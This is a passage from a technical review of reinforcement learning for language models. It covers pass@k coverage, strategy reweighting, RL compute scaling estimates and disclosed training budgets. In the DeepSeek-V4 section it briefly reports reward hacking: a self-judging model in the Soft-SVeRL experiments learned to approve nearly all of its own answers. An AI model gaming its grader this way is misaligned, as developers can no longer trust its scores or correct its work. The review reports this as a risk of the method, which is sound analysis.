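| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |

The clearest expansion was on BoxNet, a reasoning task on which the base model rarely succeeded. Training on mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems raised pass@1024 on BoxNet further, to 67.0%. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose after RL, from 16.0% to 30.0%, even though its pass@1 fell.

The AIME results are much less informative. Each competition has 30 problems, and the change in pass@1024 on each competition comes from two of them. On AIME 2024, the RL-trained model failed two problems that the base model had solved in 1,024 attempts, one of them three times and the other once. On AIME 2025, the RL-trained model solved two problems that the base model had missed, one of them only once. A model that fails a problem 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3% on it.

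Guessing also matters with this many attempts. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, random guessing would score 99% with 16 attempts, compared with 91% for the base model. A base model may therefore lead at large k partly because its guesses are more varied. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who found that the comparison can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

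Programming problems are a better test, because it is very hard to guess a program that passes the checks. On CodeContests, a set of 377 competition problems, the Qwen model trained on mathematics and programming solved 12 that the base model never solved. It also failed on 22 that the base model had solved, although its pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. One of those 22 problems asked for a sum over all pairs from a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After RL, all 1,024 programs were too slow, so in this case RL removed a skill that the model had used more than a third of the time.

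### Fewer strategies, used more often

Cheng and colleagues suspected that RL was changing which strategies the model used. For each of 240 questions, they collected 16 answers from the Qwen base model and 16 from the version trained on mathematics. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped answers with similar strategies, without being told which model had written them. Another language model checked the results.

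The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. One question required finding the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given distance apart in a list. The base model used a fast search in eight answers, compared every pair in six and sorted the positions in two. After RL, it used the fast search in all 16 answers.

In 12.7% of its answers, the RL-trained model used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. RL did not necessarily invent these strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases. A second batch of answers from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, so part of the 12.7% is probably chance. But some of the shifts are too large to be explained by chance. On one programming question, the base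 model compared all the positions directly in all 16 answers, while the RL-trained model switched to a faster search in 11.

To explain these results, the paper treats each answer as two steps, in which the model picks a strategy and then tries to carry it out. RL makes some strategies more likely on the training problems, and this change carries over to new problems to the extent that the model represents them as similar to the training problems. If RL goes on long enough, the model uses only the strategies that training supported most, in the same relative proportions as before RL.

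For example, suppose the base model approaches a new problem with strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A and B work on the training problems, but C does not. After RL, the model uses A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C never. If only B solves the new problem, the model's chance of picking the right strategy rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C does, the chance falls from 20% to zero, and pass@16 drops from as much as 97% to zero. Supervised training on demonstrations that all used A would have removed B as well, which is how this theory explains why supervised training tends to cause more forgetting.

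Reweighting existing strategies can also raise pass@1024. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of using a strategy on each attempt, it has only about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Raising the chance per attempt to 1% makes that almost certain. Coverage then expands in practice, even though the model has learned no new strategy. The theory cannot show whether RL ever creates a new strategy, because it assumes that the model chooses from a fixed list and gives every strategy on it a nonzero probability.

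### Why reweighting produces a flattening curve

The same theory gives a reason why RL scores often follow an S-shaped curve. Let u be the share of answers that use a strategy that works. In the simplest case, with one training problem and equally good strategies on each side, the policy gradient changes u at a rate of

du/dt = κ · u²(1 − u)²

where t is training time and κ is a constant. The gradient is proportional to u(1 − u), and so is the effect that a given change in the parameters has on u, which is why the product appears squared. Progress is fastest at 50% and nearly eight times slower at 10% or 90%. Solving the equation gives the following times, measured in units of the time it takes to go from 10% to 50%.

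| Answers that use a working strategy | Training time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 2 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 77 |

The model's score levels off below 100% if it often makes mistakes when carrying out a good strategy, or if some test problems need a strategy that training did not favour. Real runs should slow down somewhat less at the two ends than the table suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also small there.

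Cheng and colleagues proved that the sigmoid and a straight line on a logarithmic axis of computation both approximate such a curve over a limited range of training. They fitted both to the first 200 updates of two Qwen runs, then continued the runs to 350 updates, almost twice the computation. Both formulas fitted the early data about equally well, but the straight line better predicted later scores for the run trained on mathematics alone, and the sigmoid for the run that included programming. Predictions were reliable for mathematics up to about twice the computation, and less so for programming and planning.

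A sigmoid can fit the data well and still leave the ceiling unknown. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted curve had a ceiling of 100% and reached its midpoint only after more than a million GPU-hours. These values are not a reliable forecast. The same run had a fitted ceiling of 36% on AIME 2024, although supervised training took the same base model to 63%. The 36% ceiling is therefore evidently a limit of this RL recipe rather than of the network. Adding programming problems to the RL data raised the fitted ceiling on AIME 2024 to 47%.

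### How much the base model matters

Every result in this comparison depends on what the model could do before RL began. RL can quickly increase how often the model uses a familiar method, but it can rarely reward a method the model hardly ever tries. Strategy reweighting can therefore explain both the base-model barrier and the gains from training just 13 parameters.

A base model's initial score is still a poor guide to how much RL will improve it. Qwen3-14B-Base and DeepSeek's large base model started with nearly the same pass rate on AIME 2024, at 14.3% and 15.6%. After RL, the Qwen model reached 33.1% with 1.6 million attempts, while the DeepSeek model, now called R1-Zero, reached 77.9% with 5.3 million. R1-Zero's training was more extensive, since it had about three times as many attempts and could write answers up to four times as long. But the scores also suggest that a large model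 can have useful abilities that rarely show in a single attempt.

Gemma started higher than Qwen, at 25.9%, but the same RL recipe raised its score by only 2.5 points, compared with 18.8 for Qwen. Gemma had already been through post-training, so it may have had fewer easy gains left. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, and this experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. In the chess experiments, RL helped more after longer pretraining. Those results are stronger evidence for the effect of pretraining because all the models came from a single family.

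The boundary between pretraining and later training has also become less clear. ZAYA1-8B was trained on long worked reasoning in every phase of its pretraining, and such text made up 86% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the phase just before supervised fine-tuning. Washbourne and colleagues say these solutions often came from strong teacher models. If those teachers had learned to reason through RL, part of the benefit of earlier RL runs reached ZAYA1-8B as ordinary text, and neither its pretraining budget nor its RL budget includes the computation used in those runs.

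## What the records of large training runs show

ZAYA1-8B is a small model with an unusually full training record. The companies that train the largest models publish much less about RL: a chart with no numbers on one axis, a ratio between two generations of model, or at best a count of GPU-hours. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) used partial data like this to estimate how much frontier models gain from further RL. Ord later deposited the paper at Oxford as a preprint, without peer review.

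### Reading OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the o1 reasoning model with two plots of its accuracy on AIME. In one, accuracy rises with the computation spent on RL. In the other, it rises with inference compute, the computation a trained model spends on answering. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left off the numbers. Ord judged that each covers almost exactly a factor of 100, and reasoned as follows:

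- A hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase.
- A hundred times more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which he treated as half the inference slope.
- At half the slope, climbing from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases instead of two, which means 10,000 times more RL.

Small errors in reading the chart change the result greatly, because the slope determines an exponent. Without rounding, gaining 60 points at 16.5 points per tenfold increase requires about 4,300 times as much computation. If the RL axis covered a factor of 50 instead of 100, the answer would be about 1,200. The derivation also assumes that the line stays straight below 33% and above 66%.

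A chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, supports the slope. On another version of AIME, 10,000 times more RL raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The first three tenfold increases belong to o1 and the last to o3. The presenters did not explain the axis, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives a good reason to think that it shows RL computation alone. The weakest version of o1 on the chart used about 1/10,000 of o3's computation and still solved about a quarter of the problems, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

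The comparison with inference also depends on how the model uses the extra computation. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one answer per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 answers. Because these scores start much higher, the table compares the odds of success.

| Method | Increase in computation | Accuracy | Odds multiplied by, per tenfold increase |
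|---|---|---|---|
| Longer thinking | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 4.0 |
| More RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 2.0 |
| Choosing from 1,000 answers | 1,000 times | 74% to 93% | 1.7 |
| Voting among 64 answers | 64 times | 74% to 83% | 1.3 |

RL again has half the slope of longer thinking on a logarithmic scale, but it did slightly better than producing many answers and choosing among them. The last two rows are an imperfect comparison because they start from a finished model that was already thinking for as long as OpenAI allowed. Still, they suggest that RL is at a disadvantage only when compared with longer chains of thought.

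Ord also compared successive models. If the slope for RL is half the slope for tokens, using ten times as much RL should improve a model as much as letting it use about three times (√10) as many tokens. OpenAI had disclosed that o3 used ten times as much training computation as o1, and o1 did need about three times as many tokens to match o3. This is a reasonable test, although other changes between the models could have contributed to the difference.

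The next comparison, between o3 and GPT-5, is much weaker. It is consistent with his rule but cannot confirm it, because he had no independent figure for how much more RL GPT-5 had. The o3 model needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. He wrote that this would fit another tenfold increase in RL. If GPT-5 had only three times as much RL as o3, the same results would mean RL scales as well as longer thinking. If it had 100 times as much, RL would scale only half as well as he estimated.

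### From 10,000 to 1,000,000

The factor of 10,000 compares RL with inference. To compare RL with pretraining, Ord asked how much more RL would produce an improvement as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step in that series took about 100 times more pretraining computation. He cited Jones's board-game study and an Epoch AI estimate for the claim that 1,000 times more inference, or three tenfold increases, is worth about 100 times more training. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so the same improvement would take six, or 1,000,000 times more RL computation.

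To show what that would involve, he used the 200,000-GPU data centre where xAI trained Grok 4 as an example. A million times more computation would mean replacing each of those GPUs with five data centres of the same size.

He called this figure an educated guess, and it is much less certain than the first one. In Jones's Hex experiment, ten times more training was worth about 15 times more computation during play, so 100 times more training was worth about 225 times more, not 1,000. Using 225 lowers the final factor from 1,000,000 to about 50,000. The training in that experiment was also RL, so the same ratio may not apply to pretraining on text. The calculation also assumes that a slope measured on competition mathematics describes the broad improvement from one GPT model to the next.

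Ord noted that a shallow slope is consistent with how little information a reward carries. But if RL always extracted 10,000 times less information per FLOP than pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift to the right without becoming flatter. The curve would flatten only if each additional unit of computation provided less information than the one before.

Longer answers could have this effect. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total computation grows with the square of the number of episodes. A hundred times more computation then allows only ten times more episodes, which would halve the slope if progress depends on the logarithm of the number of episodes. A developer could partly avoid this by limiting answer length, so the slope may not be a fixed property of RL.

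### What the next tenfold increase costs

Poor returns matter little while RL is a small part of the training budget. If RL uses r times as much computation as pretraining, then increasing RL tenfold multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL relative to pretraining, before | After | Total training computation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.01 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
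| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

If RL's score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same improvement. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only 9% to total training compute, but once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord estimated that by October 2025 companies had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000.

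This part of the argument is sound even if the chart readings are wrong. But it doesn't show that developers should stop at parity, because they pay for training once and for inference every time the model is used. At Ord's exchange rate, a tenfold increase in RL lets a model reach the same performance with about a third of the tokens, which cuts the cost of answering by about 68%. Starting from parity, the increase costs nine times as much as pretraining, so it pays for itself if the company would otherwise spend more than about 13 times the pretraining cost on answers over the model's lifetime. If RL starts at 1% of the pretraining cost, the threshold is about 13% of the pretraining cost.

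*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) calculates this kind of break-even point for an image generator. Without RL, a user can generate 16 images and have another model pick the best one, which takes 28.7 seconds of GPU time per prompt. With RL, the user generates one image, which takes 1.75 seconds. The RL run took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so it starts to save computation after about 267,000 prompts. A newer RL method used about 90 hours on faster GPUs and would break even after about 36,000 prompts. A better algorithm can therefore matter more than a better ratio of RL to inference.

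### Thin data and better algorithms

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord. It agrees that for tasks a model can already solve with more thinking, adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL. But it recommends caution about the factor of 10,000, because the axes have no numbers, the slopes come from a few points, and outsiders don't know the details that often affect scaling trends.

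OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient at the time. When RL is 1% of the compute budget, halving the compute it uses saves only 0.5% of the total. Epoch AI expects that algorithms and training tasks have improved considerably since then. It points to ScaleRL, whose curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's in experiments much smaller than OpenAI's. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases required, so it would reduce the factor of 10,000 to 100 and the factor of 1,000,000 to 1,000. The improvement may not be as large in a frontier run, but Ord's factors describe particular methods from 2024 and 2025, not RL in general.

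The other part of the reply is that inference is getting cheaper. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by only a factor of about three in eight months, or about five per year.

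At these rates, a 100-fold increase in inference costs would disappear in two to three years. That makes relying on long answers less of a burden, but it does not make RL scale better. The trend may also slow, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks can overstate the abilities of the small distilled models responsible for some of the savings.

#### Who gets credit for a longer answer?

A deeper problem with the exchange rate is that RL can raise the level at which extra inference stops helping. Suppose a model never solves more than 40% of a set of tasks, however long it thinks, but can reach 80% after RL. No amount of inference would have let the original model match that. A comparison of slopes does not show this because it covers only the range in which both methods still help. Epoch AI cites many of METR's longer tasks as examples of work that models could not do at any inference budget before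 further RL.

Ord doesn't deny this. He argues that the first round of RL improved performance mainly by letting models make good use of much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one of his examples, and that this may be RL's most important legacy for language models. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to divide the credit between RL and inference. Suppose a base model scores 20% at any length, while the RL-trained model scores 25% with short answers and 60% with long ones. Ord's method attributes 5 points of the gain to RL and 35 to inference. But longer answers would not have raised the score without RL, so we could just as well attribute all 40 points to RL.

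Ord's method is better for estimating the cost of each use of the model, because the model has to write long answers every time to gain the 35 points. The full 40 points is the better figure for deciding whether to run RL at all.

### What developers have disclosed

The clearest figures come from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining and only 5,000 for post-training, including supervised fine-tuning and RL. For R1-Zero, trained from the same base model, *DeepSeek-R1* reports using 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* rounds this to 100,000 and gives the share as 3.75% of pretraining GPU-hours. Training R1 took about 41,000 more GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the two runs cost about $285,000.

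Outside estimates can be far off even for a relatively open company. Before Epoch AI had these figures, it put DeepSeek-R1's RL at about $1 million, or 20% of the pretraining cost. The hours DeepSeek disclosed for both runs come to about 5%. An error of a factor of four wouldn't be surprising for models whose developers reveal even less.

RL can use an even smaller share of computation when a model is first trained on another model's reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that RL used less than 1% as much computation as pretraining for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01% as much for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 or an OpenAI model, so these figures, like ZAYA1-8B's, exclude the RL that trained the teacher models.

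#### Grok 4

At the other extreme, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes an RL run "at pretraining scale" on the company's 200,000-GPU cluster. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* notes that xAI claimed it used ten times as much computation on RL as it had for Grok 3. A chart in the launch video showed RL and pretraining in different colours, which Ord took to suggest that RL now used as much computation as pretraining.

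xAI reported smooth improvement over the run, but it had also made training six times more compute-efficient and extended the training problems from mostly mathematics and programming to many other fields. Grok 4 could use a web browser and run code as well. The company's results therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the tenfold increase in RL. They do show that at least one company considered RL worth scaling to around the point where Ord's arithmetic makes further increases expensive.

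#### Muse Spark

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives curves instead of totals. On the training problems, pass@1 and pass@16 both rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. The rise in pass@16 is evidence that RL did not simply make the model more consistent at the expense of variety, at least up to 16 attempts.

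These curves cannot be compared directly with Ord's slope, because they measure computation in steps, and a step takes more computation when answers are longer. Meta penalised long thinking when training Muse Spark. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally lengthened its answers again and improved further. During the middle phase, RL evidently reduced the inference compute the model used.

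#### MiMo-V2.6

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), by the Chinese company Xiaomi, is the most detailed recent account of a large run. It reports that Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the Pro model, which uses 42 billion of its 1.02 trillion parameters for each token, and $0.9 million on RL for the smaller Flash model, which uses 15 billion of its 310 billion. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL and Flash from 48.7 to 65.7.

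Flash after RL therefore did better than Pro before RL. This is a rough sign that RL can make up for a smaller model. However, Xiaomi pretrained Flash on 48 trillion tokens of text and other media, but Pro on only 30 trillion, and the RL tasks were largely programming.

For Pro, generating attempts took 43.8% of the RL cost, training on them 43.5%, and grading them 12.7%. The simple FLOP count would put generation at only a quarter of the computation and grading at zero. Grading took such a large share because a language model examined many attempts in detail, sometimes running additional tests, to distinguish good solutions from ones that merely passed.

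Xiaomi's timeline covers 30 updates, each of which used about 25,000 attempts averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. If those updates were the whole run, Pro processed about 80 to 110 billion tokens in RL, or roughly 0.3% of the 30 trillion it processed in pretraining. But RL's share of the cost was probably much higher. Xiaomi does not give the cost of pretraining, but at DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour it would have been about $12 million. RL would then have cost about 20% as much as pretraining.

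Most of this gap presumably comes from slow generation, very long contexts and grading. Such estimates could easily be off by a factor of two, but they show why "RL as a share of training" means little unless the unit is stated.

#### Smaller open projects

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours used in each stage of training a model for Indian languages. RL took 763 GPU-hours, compared with about 17,200 for supervised fine-tuning and 35,000 for continued pretraining of an existing model. These figures leave out tests, discarded runs and retries.

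That omission probably matters more for RL than for pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its developers ran each stage of post-training several times because theory offers less guidance on which settings to use for RL. Post-training, including supervised fine-tuning and RL, took about nine days, but pretraining still accounted for most of the GPU-hours. A company that reports only its final RL run may be leaving out much of the computation it used to make that run work.

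| Model | Disclosed RL computation | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% of GPU-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 GPU-hours | Under 1% of FLOP, estimated |
| Grok 4 | Ten times Grok 3's | About equal, from a launch chart |
| Muse Spark | Curves by number of steps | Not disclosed |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million | About 20% of cost, estimated |
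| Indian-language model | 763 GPU-hours | 2% of continued pretraining's GPU-hours |

### The forecast a year later

In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to parity but had not quite reached it. He thought they might manage one more tenfold increase in RL beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Earlier that year, Epoch AI had made a milder forecast. If RL kept growing tenfold every few months, Epoch expected it to catch up with the largest training budgets within about a year, and then to grow only as fast as total training computation, about fourfold a year.

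At that rate, and with a constant share of the budget, another tenfold increase in RL compute would take about 20 months. RL scaling would therefore slow a lot after parity but not stop. It would also no longer be cheap, so the two forecasts are compatible.

The results for Muse Spark and MiMo-V2.6 show that RL has continued to improve models since then. They give some reason to doubt Ord's more sweeping remark that AI companies may have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. They provide little evidence about his cost forecast, because Meta did not disclose its RL budget and Xiaomi's was probably well below parity.

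The newer models also improved for other reasons. Meta says its new pretraining methods can produce a model as capable as its previous one, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation. Xiaomi followed RL with on-policy distillation from several specialised teacher models, so its models' final scores do not come from RL alone. Companies can also let their models think for longer, the form of scaling that Ord expected to continue.

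Statements from company insiders help only a little. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI researcher attributed o3's improvement to its larger amount of RL. He was in a much better position to know than anyone outside the company, but his statement does not show how much of the improvement would have remained if o3 had answered with as few tokens as o1.

To measure that, researchers would need checkpoints of one model after different amounts of RL, tested with the same number of tokens per answer. *MiMo-V2.6* comes closest, since it reports both scores and token use during RL. But token use generally rose with the scores, so we can't tell from the curves how much better the model became at a fixed answer length.

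Xiaomi's run is also the best available test of whether RL is still cheap. Gaining 14 points on DeepSWE for $2.6 million looks like a good deal in 2026, at least for a developer that had not yet reached parity. If RL cost about 20% as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL spending would multiply Xiaomi's total training cost by about 2.6. The cost forecast was mainly about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and it remains untested for them because none of these records shows how much of their current training budgets goes to RL.

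## Why reinforcement learning is used despite its cost

RL was cheap while it was a small part of the training budget, but supervised data can also be cheap to buy or write, so low cost alone doesn't explain why developers chose RL. To be the better choice, RL has to provide something that demonstrations cannot, or produce demonstrations that would not otherwise exist.

### Checking what nobody can demonstrate

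Supervised learning needs someone who can do the task, while RL only needs a person or program that can recognise success, which is often much easier. For example, a programmer who doesn't know how to make a program run ten times faster can still time every attempt.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a program can check each step. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. By working with the checking program, it then generated a hundred million more, which is more than any company could have hired mathematicians to write.

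This reason explains only part of current practice, because many RL tasks already come with an answer. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a model for coding agents, which run commands and edit files to complete a task. The developers kept a coding task only if its tests passed with a reference solution and failed when nothing was changed. They could therefore have used supervised training on the solutions. But a reference solution usually shows only the finished code, not how to find the fault or what to do when the first repair fails. RL can use the test results to reward that whole process without anyone having to record it.

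Other tasks have no automatic check, so the usual method is to collect human ratings and train a separate model to predict them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the model grades answers against written criteria and RL also improves its grading. DeepSeek says this requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. The approach is risky because the reward is only as good as the model's judgement. In the *Soft-SVeRL* experiments, a model that judged its own answers without safeguards learned to approve almost everything.

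A check is also useless if the model never succeeds. RL therefore has the clearest advantage when nobody can or will demonstrate a solution but the model already finds one occasionally.

### Going beyond the demonstrator

A model that perfectly imitates people copies their mistakes, just as a distilled model copies its teacher's. But a model that learns to give the most common answer among several people can do better than any of them. For example, if three people each answer 70% of two-choice questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer is right 78% of the time. Such a model will still never give an answer that none of them would have considered.

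*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) compared imitation with self-play by training two networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves of strong human players from records of their games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random play and learned only from games against itself. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better within 24 hours, even though the human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

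The self-play network got far more data and computation than the network trained on human games. The human games contained about 30 million positions, while the 4.9 million self-play games, at about 200 moves each, contained nearly a billion. AlphaGo Zero also ran 1,600 simulations before each move, or roughly 1.6 trillion in total. The comparison shows that self-play could keep improving a player after imitation of the available human games had stopped helping. Because the amounts of data and computation were so different, it doesn't show that self-play improves a player more per position or per FLOP.

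#### Why self-play is a favourable case

An agent that plays against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength. It wins about half its games, so each result carries close to one bit of information. Against a fixed opponent 1,000 Elo points stronger, it would win about one game in 320, and each result would carry only 0.03 bits.

AlphaGo Zero's search also supplies a training target for every position, as in the later AlphaZero experiments. A later version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The search therefore chose far better moves than the network it was used to train, and it improved whenever the network did.

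Few language tasks have these advantages. A mathematics problem does not get harder as the model improves, and conversations have no exact rules that a program could use to look ahead. Developers can partly make up for the fixed difficulty by adjusting the tasks. IQuest Research, for example, estimated difficulty from repeated attempts and added requirements to tasks that the agent solved too easily.

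Rewards from human judges can also limit an agent in the same way imitation does. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent cannot discover a better strategy if its judges don't recognise the strategy's value. They recommend grounded rewards, which measure what happens in the world. For example, a materials researcher's agent would be rewarded for the measured strength of a new material rather than for an expert's opinion of the recipe.

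### Learning from one's own mistakes

Jiang and colleagues pointed out that when a model learns by imitation, a single mistake can take it into unfamiliar situations, where it may make more.

Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that an imitator departs from the expert's action with probability ε at each step, as measured in situations the expert encounters, and that a bad step costs at most 1. Over T steps, the imitator's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

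T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps where the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps it can spoil. In ordinary supervised learning, one error doesn't affect the next example, so the expected total loss would be only Tε.

How close the imitator comes to this limit depends on whether it can recover after leaving the right path. The table shows the average share of steps that go wrong if the imitator has a 0.1% chance of leaving the path at each step.

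| Steps in the task | Recovers at once | Needs ten steps on average | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 90% |

Compounding errors are most serious in long tasks where mistakes are hard to notice or undo. A coding agent that breaks a test can often restore the earlier code, but one that misunderstands the request may build on its mistake for hours.

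RL trains the model on the situations its own actions lead to, including the bad ones, so it can learn to recover. Supervised learning can do this too. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger, in which the learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those labels. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with limited loss, the total loss from the learner's mistakes grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T². On-policy distillation is similar, with a stronger model as the expert.

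This reason for RL is therefore strongest when no such expert is available. A developer with access to a better model than the one being trained can query it for the next action at every step. The developer of the best model has no better one to query, and may only be able to check how the task turned out.

Sometimes the mistakes come from a gap in the training data. An IQuest-Q1 model made 35 errors in one long task because it used the wrong names and parameters for unfamiliar tools. An agent built on the model traced such failures across 6,054 tool calls and found that the training data overwhelmingly used one format. The developers approved a training run with more varied formats, which used 2.35 billion tokens and about 939 GPU-hours. If a developer can identify a recurring mistake this precisely, better examples may fix it more directly than a reward at the end of a long task.

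### Searching first and teaching afterwards

RL and supervised training can also work together. Anthony, Tian and Barber described a method called expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). It repeats a short cycle:

1. A network suggests promising moves.
2. A search uses those suggestions to look ahead and find better moves.
3. Supervised training teaches the network to choose the better moves directly.
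4. The improved network guides the next search.

AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way. Rejection fine-tuning is a simple version for language models, in which repeated attempts and a check replace the search. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one correct solution. The developer can then fine-tune the model on that solution and use the same solution to train other models without repeating the attempts.

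*IQuest-Q1* describes a similar step before the model's main post-training. The developers built over a million software tasks, had an agent using an earlier model attempt each one, and kept the valid and complete records as supervised training text.

#### Specialists that teach one model

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a larger version of this division of labour. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or programming, with supervised fine-tuning and then RL with GRPO. It also trained different specialists for short and long reasoning by changing the length limits and the penalties for long answers.

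More than ten of these specialists then taught a single model by on-policy distillation. Training minimised

L = Σ wᵢ · D_KL(π_student ‖ π_expert i)

where wᵢ is the weight given to expert i. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's token probabilities are from the expert's. This stage entirely replaced one in which DeepSeek had used RL on a mixture of tasks.

DeepSeek compared the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, not just the token the student had written. Suppose there are three possible tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the expert gives them 5%, 35% and 60%. Scoring only the written token gives −2.3, +0.15 or +1.1, depending on which one the student picked. The average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.89, but any single score can be far from it. Comparing all three tokens gives this average directly,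 so the training signal is less noisy.

Scoring every possible token takes more memory and computation than scoring only the written token. DeepSeek reduced the memory needed by storing the expert models' last internal state for each token and recalculating the probabilities when training needed them. IQuest Research scored only the written token. It assigned one of its four expert models to each task and limited how large a score could be.

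DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the loss of performance that often results from merging the specialists' parameters or using RL on all areas together. This seems plausible, since RL on one task can interfere with another. Training the specialists separately should also let a developer repeat a failed coding run without repeating the mathematics run. But to show that the method uses computation better, someone would have to compare it with joint RL at the same total compute, counting the training of every specialist.

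As with the models distilled from R1, the teachers had first needed RL to learn the skill. Distillation then passed it on to other models with less computation than RL.

### Human data or experience?

Silver and Sutton think that experience will eventually matter far more than human data. They argue that progress from supervised learning on human data alone is "demonstrably slowing". They also argue that people have already written most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model, and that AI companies have used it or soon will. Experience can keep growing because an agent encounters new situations as it improves.

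That last claim is hard to see in DeepSeek's latest results. The table shows scores for its base models, before RL or any other post-training.

| Test | V3.2, 37 billion active parameters | V4-Flash, 13 billion | V4-Pro, 49 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
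| Programming (HumanEval) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Flash beat V3.2 on three of these tests with about a third of the active parameters. DeepSeek credits better data, architecture and training methods. V4-Pro gained most on factual questions and less on mathematics, and it improved on one programming test but did worse on the other. Pretraining could evidently still be improved in 2026. But V4-Pro has over twice as many total parameters as V3.2, and its data included records from AI agents, so we can't tell from the table how much useful human text remains.

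#### Sutton's objection to language models

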